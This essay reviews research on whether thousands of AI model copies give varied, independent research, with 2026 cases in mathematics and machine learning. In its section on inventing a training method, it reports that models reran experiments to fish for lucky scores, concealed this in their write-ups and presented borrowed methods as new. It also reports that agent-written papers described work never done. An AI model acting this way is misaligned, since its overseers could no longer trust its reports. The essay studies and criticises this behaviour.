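Models also repeat themselves when they propose research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the ideas in real papers with ideas that models produced from the same related work. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range of types, and a disproportionate share combined existing approaches. This held across model families and scientific fields.

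Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 models the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for hypotheses that would extend each one. Ten hypotheses about a materials paper counted as 2.9 distinct ones by the Vendi score when they came from a single model, and as 3.6 when they came from ten different models. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

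The low scores partly reflect the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, since ten different hypotheses about one paper would still share its subject and vocabulary. The small gain from using ten models is more informative. It suggests that a laboratory would add little variety by buying access to its competitors' models.

All the models were given the same paper, though, and different contexts can make their ideas much more varied. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku proposed one research direction for each of 24 researchers, based on information about that researcher. Once near-duplicates were merged, 22 distinct directions remained. There is also some evidence that methods vary, as *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that carried out whole empirical studies as methodologically diverse.

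### Shared mistakes

A laboratory can throw away duplicate ideas, but it has no easy way to notice what every copy has missed. Questions with known answers give some indication of how often all the copies miss the same thing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one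 model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Models from the same family tend to be even more alike. For models that interpret images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and calculates that 17 such models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

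Copies of a single model are an even more extreme case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make the same rough numerical estimates many times. For each question, a model's answers scattered around their average, and this scatter was almost perfectly independent between runs. But the average was wrong, and every run shared that error. Averaging the answers of a thousand copies would remove the scatter but not the shared error.

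### The best of a thousand copies

Since a breakthrough depends on the best result, a laboratory needs to know how much correlation reduces the best of many tries. Suppose the value of each copy's result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and any two copies' results have correlation ρ. The result of copy *i* is then

X<sub>i</sub> = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · E<sub>i</sub>

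where *U* is a part that all copies share and *E*<sub>i</sub> is a part of the copy's own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of language models in the same way. The shared part is the same for every copy, so choosing the best copy can't improve it, and on average it is zero. Only the copies' own parts contribute to the expected best:

expected best of n = √(1 − ρ) · m<sub>n</sub>

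Here *m*<sub>n</sub> is the expected best of *n* independent tries, about 3.24 for 1,000 tries and 3.85 for 10,000. The table gives the expected best in standard deviations and the number of independent tries that would match it.

| Correlation ρ | Best of 1,000 copies | As good as | Best of 10,000 copies | As good as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1,000 tries | 3.85 | 10,000 tries |
| 0.3 | 2.71 | 180 tries | 3.22 | 940 tries |
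| 0.6 | 2.05 | 30 tries | 2.44 | 80 tries |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 4 tries | 1.22 | 5 or 6 tries |

A moderate correlation does limited harm. At 0.3, the best of a thousand copies' ideas is on average about half a standard deviation worse than if the ideas were independent. A model whose average idea is that much better than a human's would make up for the loss. This may be roughly what happened with the product ideas. GPT-4's were less varied than the students', but seven times as likely to be among the 10% that customers most wanted to buy.

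At a correlation of 0.9, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies improves the expected best result by only 0.2 standard deviations. The outcome also depends heavily on the part the copies share. In about one project in seven, the best of 1,000 copies would be worse than an average single try, which would almost never happen with independent researchers.

Nobody has measured ρ for research results. If it were 0.77, like the correlation between the forecasting errors, 1,000 copies would be equivalent to about ten independent tries. At 0.2, within the human range, they would be equivalent to roughly 300. These numbers are only illustrations, because errors in forecasts are not the same as the value of research projects, and ρ would presumably fall if the copies had different contexts.

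The formula also describes typical correlation better than extreme cases. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed together on about 3% of questions. A statistical model of the same kind as the formula, fitted to their average correlation, predicts far fewer such failures. A laboratory that measured the average correlation between its copies would probably underestimate how often they all fail at once.

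### Ideas that no copy proposes

A more serious omission is that in the formula every copy has some chance of reaching any result, so enough copies will always get there. Real models may give some ideas almost no chance. If a single copy proposes an idea with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* isolated copies proposes it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If *p* is one in a thousand, 10,000 copies are almost certain to find the idea, but if *p* is one in a billion, their chance is 0.001%, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to 0.01%. A human population can do much better because its members differ. If ten people out of 10,000 have an unusual background that gives each of them a 10% chance of having the idea, the chance that somebody has it is 65%, even if the other 9,990 would never think of it.

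Such a gap can come from the training data. Djajadikerta (2026), in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that people on low ground died more often and concluded that bad air collected there, but the actual cause was contaminated water from the Thames, which was closer to the low districts. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted where the next outbreak would strike, but couldn't have come up with the idea of a microorganism in the water, because the records contained nothing of the kind. Ten thousand copies trained on the same records would have had the same limit. Copies that can run experiments could overcome it by examining the water, but only if one of them thought to do so.

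Terwiesch and colleagues looked for ideas of this sort by measuring how far each student's product idea was from the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.55 to 0.48, but the distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. However, in a comparison with GPT-4's ideas, customers were less willing to buy the student products that were farther from any AI idea. Much of what the model missed was therefore no great commercial loss. This is less reassuring for science, where a disruptive idea may look unattractive at first.

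### Three sources of variety

Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to benefit from variety as human groups do, because they think the benefits come from the structure of hard problems. A hard problem has many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones these are. If one researcher gets stuck on such an approach, another who reasons differently may not. Singer and Garzino Demo cite a mathematical result by Hong and Page that, on sufficiently difficult problems, a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of experts. They add that AI agents can disagree without the friction that disagreement causes among people.

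They describe three ways in which agents can differ:

- Random sampling: copies of one model write different things because chance affects each word, and a setting called temperature controls how much.
- Assigned perspectives: prompts ask one copy to reason as an economist, for instance, and another as a political theorist.
- Different models: developers train agents on different data or build them with different architectures.

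Singer and Garzino Demo think that assigned perspectives can make copies of one model reason in usefully different ways. But they don't think having a model argue with itself is enough. If its training data lack information about a certain chemical interaction, a copy playing the critic will generally lack it too. They therefore put the most value on using different models. They also want some groups of agents to work in isolation, so that a cautious manager can't stop a wild idea before anyone has developed it.

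A new prompt may bring out ideas that a model can form but rarely proposes. If the model can't form an idea with what it knows, it needs new information or new weights. A different model has different weights, but the studies of shared mistakes suggest that today's models have many of the same gaps, even when different companies built them separately.

### Tests of the remedies

Terwiesch and colleagues tested examples of all three sources on the product task. The table gives their diversity scores for sets of ideas.

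| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with randomly generated personas | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o with no special instructions | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o at the lowest temperature | 0.62 |
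| GPT-4o told twice to make existing ideas bolder | 0.58 |

Adding randomness does the least to make answers more varied. Raising the temperature from 0 to its usual value of 1 increased diversity by only 0.06, and higher values often produced nonsense. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

Prompts can do more, but their effects are hard to predict. Personas made GPT-4o's ideas nearly as varied as the students'. But when Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier study, they found that random personas had made GPT-4's business ideas more alike in all four comparisons. Asking for bolder ideas failed because the model kept adding the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. Copies of an AI researcher asked for "disruptive" projects might similarly all propose the same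 one.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, studied ways to get more varied ideas from copies that can't see one another's work. Each set of 150 copies wrote stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects. Some copies had an extra instruction to make their answer stand out from others that might be written for the same task. For all three models tested, the instruction made the answers somewhat more varied, raised the automatic quality scores and used only about 10% more tokens.

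Giving the copies a plan worked better. One copy proposed five broad directions, and the researchers assigned 30 copies to each. Combining the plan with the instruction to stand out gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. The 150 copies count as one AI team by the definition used here because they follow a common plan, although they never exchange a message. In this case, one large team explored more widely than 150 teams of one. But the same model chose all five directions, so the plan was limited to directions that the model would generate.

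It is also unclear how often prompts produce new ideas rather than just new wording. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. With the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance. This fits the view that prompts mainly make a model use its rarer ideas more often.

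Pooling models from different companies made the product ideas almost as varied as the students'. But the pool scored only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo by itself, so using the most varied single model would have done nearly as well. Bisht and colleagues also found only a small gain from using ten models. The gain was larger when Chen and colleagues replaced two of the three DeepSeek agents in their groups with other models, so mixing models is worth trying, but it can't be relied on to produce independent researchers.

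### Training copies to differ

Trammell is more hopeful about the long run. He accepts that copies are now much less varied than people, but points out that developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a human brain. Further training, including training that continues while the agents work, should eventually allow AI teams to be more varied than human ones. For example, a developer could train one agent only on physics from before 1900 and another to distrust a field's standard assumptions.

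Some of the sameness also seems to come from training models on people's preferences between answers. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that this training reduces the variety of what a model writes. Developers could use less of it, or reward unusual answers as well as popular ones.

Shahhosseini and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, that methods for training models to be original often work well for storytelling but are hard to apply to research, where an idea also has to be sound. It is much easier to reward a model for strange stories than for strange hypotheses, because a story can't be wrong in the way a hypothesis can.

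In practice, a laboratory can make 10,000 copies of its best model almost for free, while 10,000 specialists would each need training, and many would be worse researchers than the original. At a correlation of 0.3, variety isn't worth much loss of quality, but at 0.9 it would be worth a large loss, and even a few dozen specialists that think differently might be a better investment than thousands more copies. Trammell's argument therefore seems right about what is possible, but laboratories may not train specialists unless they can measure how much research they lose because their copies are so similar.

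### When copies count as separate teams

Isolated copies most resemble many small teams when the model occasionally proposes a good idea and the laboratory can recognize it by testing. Each extra copy is then another chance to produce the idea, and giving each team different data, papers or earlier results improves the odds further. If the model approaches a problem in only one way, the copies amount to one team with one set of blind spots, so neither separating them nor adding more will help.

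A laboratory could estimate which situation it is in. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring variety over the whole set of accepted proposals. One simple statistical method divides the number of ideas that only one copy has proposed by the total number of proposals, which estimates the chance that the next copy will propose something new. Suppose 100 isolated copies make one proposal each, and these contain 12 different ideas, three of which appear only once. The chance is then about 3%. With a chance this low, the laboratory should change the contexts or the model before running another thousand copies.

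This count can't detect ideas that the model never proposes. To find those, the laboratory needs to compare the copies' ideas with ideas from outside the model, such as those of human researchers. Djajadikerta suggests a larger experiment, in which researchers would run separate populations of AI agents and test whether small, isolated teams rethink a field's basic concepts more often than large, connected ones. If all the agents were copies of one model and the researchers found no difference, the result would be hard to interpret. Team size might not matter, or the small teams might never have been independent.

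## AI research at scale in 2026: results in mathematics and machine learning

In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 copies of an unreleased AI model to work as one team on a famous problem in mathematics. In October it published hundreds of results from the same model, most of them by a single copy working alone. Disruption scores for this work won't mean much for about ten years, since they depend on how later researchers cite it. But OpenAI has said a good deal about how it organized the copies, which gives some indication of where the new ideas came from.

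### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In their solution, a vortex spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

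According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the project went roughly as follows.

1. On September 1, staff launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Agents could message members of their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.
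3. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They proved that a singularity can form there even with no outside force, which surprised the staff.
4. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
5. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them.
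6. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The successful group counts as one AI team of 10,000 because its members exchanged messages. The other groups started as separate teams but became less independent once staff began passing insights between them.

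OpenAI doesn't say what roles the agents had within a group, whether an orchestrator directed them, or how many groups there were. It also doesn't say whether smaller groups tried Navier–Stokes and failed. Without this information, we can't calculate the team's L-ratio or tell whether the decisive idea came from one agent or from many.

During the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. That is a lot of work between messages, given that Kim and colleagues gave their teams an average of 4,800 tokens for a whole task. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs, so most pairs never exchanged a message unless agents often wrote to many others at once.

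Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the team's cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison worked out that the tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

The order of events looks a little like the pattern Wu and colleagues reported among people. Around 100 agents produced the surprising Euler result, and 10,000 agents then developed it into a solution to a harder problem. But staff had picked the Euler problem because they thought it was easier, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a larger group would have solved it too. A hundred agents is also a large team by human standards.

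### The credit dispute and who found the direction

Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working largely autonomously, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions seem right, because the agents did the mathematics, while people chose the problems, made sure somebody was looking for a breakdown, and decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result.

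It is less clear whether the agents found their method without outside help. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realized the rumors were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an external force. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

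OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. According to Live Science, OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

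Even a rumor with no mathematical content would have been useful, because it suggested that problems of this kind could now be solved. If the method itself came from outside, the project would show that a large team of copies can carry out a very difficult plan, but not that it can come up with one. Shared weights make this harder to judge because every copy has access to any idea the model learned in training, so many agents that arrive at the same idea separately may not have discovered it independently.

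In November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that month. Two people working with AI thus proved a stronger result than OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents had, although the two had more time and could read OpenAI's proof first.

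### One copy per problem

OpenAI's October release used almost the opposite arrangement. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups. The papers in each group solved a problem or made substantial progress on one.

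| | Navier–Stokes, September | 722 manuscripts, October |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | One, after work on several others | About 4,000 |
| Agents per problem | About 10,000 in the successful group | Mostly one |
| Help from staff during the work | New prompts based on other groups' insights | Mostly none after the first prompt |
| Computing | About 130 billion tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average |
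| Outcome | One Millennium problem solved | Solutions or progress on 372 problems |

The model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. The compute figure in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* implies that the 372 results together took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, not counting failed attempts. We can't convert this into tokens, but one copy working for a few hours can now clearly do research that mathematicians consider worth publishing.

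This arrangement also avoids much of the harm that shared weights can cause, because copies with identical habits of thought still produce different results when each has a different problem. But the variety comes from the list of problems, which human mathematicians had posed over many years, often because they had noticed something odd or wanted to know how far a method would go. If a laboratory asked 4,000 copies to choose their own problems, the list would probably be much less varied.

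The copies could still have shared blind spots. About 3,600 problems remained without a published result, and adding copies would help with these only if a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how often that happens or how it chose the problems.

### New methods for old questions

The October release is also the best evidence so far that a model can produce an original idea. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to satisfy even a small share of the rules in puzzles where each rule links two variables. If it is true, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard for many optimization problems, which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists.

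Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine what they have read. If other researchers build on the new construction rather than on the earlier partial results, the proof will be disruptive in Wu and colleagues' sense.

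Most of the October results came from single copies, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether this proof did. If a single copy found it, the proof would show that a copy can produce a highly original idea without a team, but not that a team would have prevented the idea.

Research can be disruptive by raising a new question as well as by introducing a new method, and the 1987 paper on self-organized criticality did this for physicists. The strongly developmental Bose–Einstein paper instead achieved something physicists had been trying to do for decades. All of OpenAI's results resemble the Bose–Einstein paper in this respect, because people had already decided what the agents should look for. The results are therefore good evidence about whether copies can find new answers, but they provide almost none about whether copies would ask new questions.

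Many mathematicians think that solving a problem can still fall short of the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, from September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that companies harm mathematics when they use such problems as a benchmark.

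Their distinction matters for disruption because a computer check can establish that a proof is correct, but other mathematicians will change how they work only if they understand its ideas and can use them elsewhere. A proof that nobody learns from could settle a question without changing the rest of the field. OpenAI has promised to improve the explanations in its papers and to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI. Whether the October proofs are disruptive may depend as much on that work as on how the company organized the agents.

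### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at inventing methods in machine learning. In Owen and Bye's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way to improve a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

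GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented methods based on existing work as new.

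A laboratory with thousands of copies could have this problem even if every copy were honest. Suppose 1,000 copies each propose a useless method and test it once. By chance, the best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the laboratory keeps the highest score, it will pick a lucky run, and more copies will make the winner look more impressive. It would have to test the winner again on new runs. A computer check of a proof has no such random error, which is one reason using thousands of copies works so well in mathematics.

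Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Neither matched the original paper. In these cases, a laboratory could have run a thousand copies of a model trained on a good idea and still gained little from it.

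### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used less structured tasks. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agent's paper. One question was how the personas that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from earlier data.

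Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate funds for experiments, and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents. It ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help, except with one software bug. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own initial approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the results were poor. Because the agents always began with the most ambitious idea, this pushed them towards the least interesting one. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when the first method showed some promise, and ignored the other two.

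Criticism from other AI systems didn't help the agents much. One reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and over fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

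Unlike the models in Owen and Bye's test, these agents didn't hide or misrepresent results. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. One reason may be that they had no numerical score to beat.

### Caution, narrow search or poor judgment

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or became locked into an early conclusion. Caution doesn't explain the results well, since a cautious agent would be unlikely to start with its most ambitious idea. The search also wasn't narrow at first, although it soon became so. The main fault seems to have been poor judgment about evidence. The agents treated a weak test as enough reason to abandon an idea, and couldn't tell which criticisms were fatal.

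Published results can be a misleading measure of how bold AI research is. An observer who saw only the finished papers, with their modest negative results and many caveats, might wrongly conclude that the agents had been cautious from the start.

Whether more copies would help depends on why the judgment is bad. Suppose a small test has only a 30% chance of showing that a sound idea works. If ten separate agents each run the test on different data, there is a 97% chance that at least one keeps the idea. They will also keep more bad ideas. If a worthless idea has a 5% chance of passing each test, there is a 40% chance that at least one agent keeps it. But if the test is badly designed and could never show the effect, all ten agents may use the same design and drop the idea.

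The evidence points more towards the second kind of failure. Both agents made similar mistakes, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with different software. The sample is small, at five runs including two pilots, but it suggests that extra copies would often repeat mistakes instead of correcting them. Adding more critics might not help either, since the agents had already received the right criticisms and failed to act on them.

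Agents can do poor research even when given a good direction. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each provided a paper, an unpublished idea for following it up, and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

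In mathematics, people also supplied the direction, but a computer could check many of the answers. Agents do well at machine-learning research too when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues' examples include Wen and colleagues' parallel Claude agents, which did better than people in a limited comparison. The contrast between OpenAI's successes and the rejected papers therefore probably depends more on how easily an agent can check its work than on the size of its team.

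These failures may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye likewise say that recent models did far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

### Separating team size from everything else

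None of these cases isolates the effect of team size. The Navier–Stokes team had more agents than the October projects, but it also worked on a different problem, used far more computing power and got repeated help from staff. The model was also still in training, so the October copies may have been more capable than the September ones. The machine-learning tests used other models, and their tasks are harder to check.

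These results also provide little evidence about the value of giving copies different starting directions. OpenAI assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups, but reported no comparison with groups that chose their own. *AReaL-RSI* made such a comparison and found that different research roles helped, but a faster program is not necessarily based on a more original idea.

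OpenAI could run a much better test with the roughly 3,600 problems on which it published no result. It could randomly assign each problem to one of three arrangements: 100 copies that exchange messages, ten separate teams of ten, or 100 copies working alone. Every arrangement would use the same version of the model and the same number of tokens per problem, and staff would not help the copies. This test would keep the number of agents fixed and vary how they are divided, whereas Trammell's proposed experiment would vary the number to find out how quickly they make progress.

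Counting the solved problems would show which arrangement is most productive. To learn about disruption, mathematicians would also have to judge whether each proof used a new method or extended a familiar one, without knowing which arrangement it came from. The failed attempts would be just as useful. If 100 separate copies tried only three approaches to a problem in total, separating them added little variety. If a connected team started with twenty approaches and dropped nineteen within an hour, that would be direct evidence that working as one team narrows the search.
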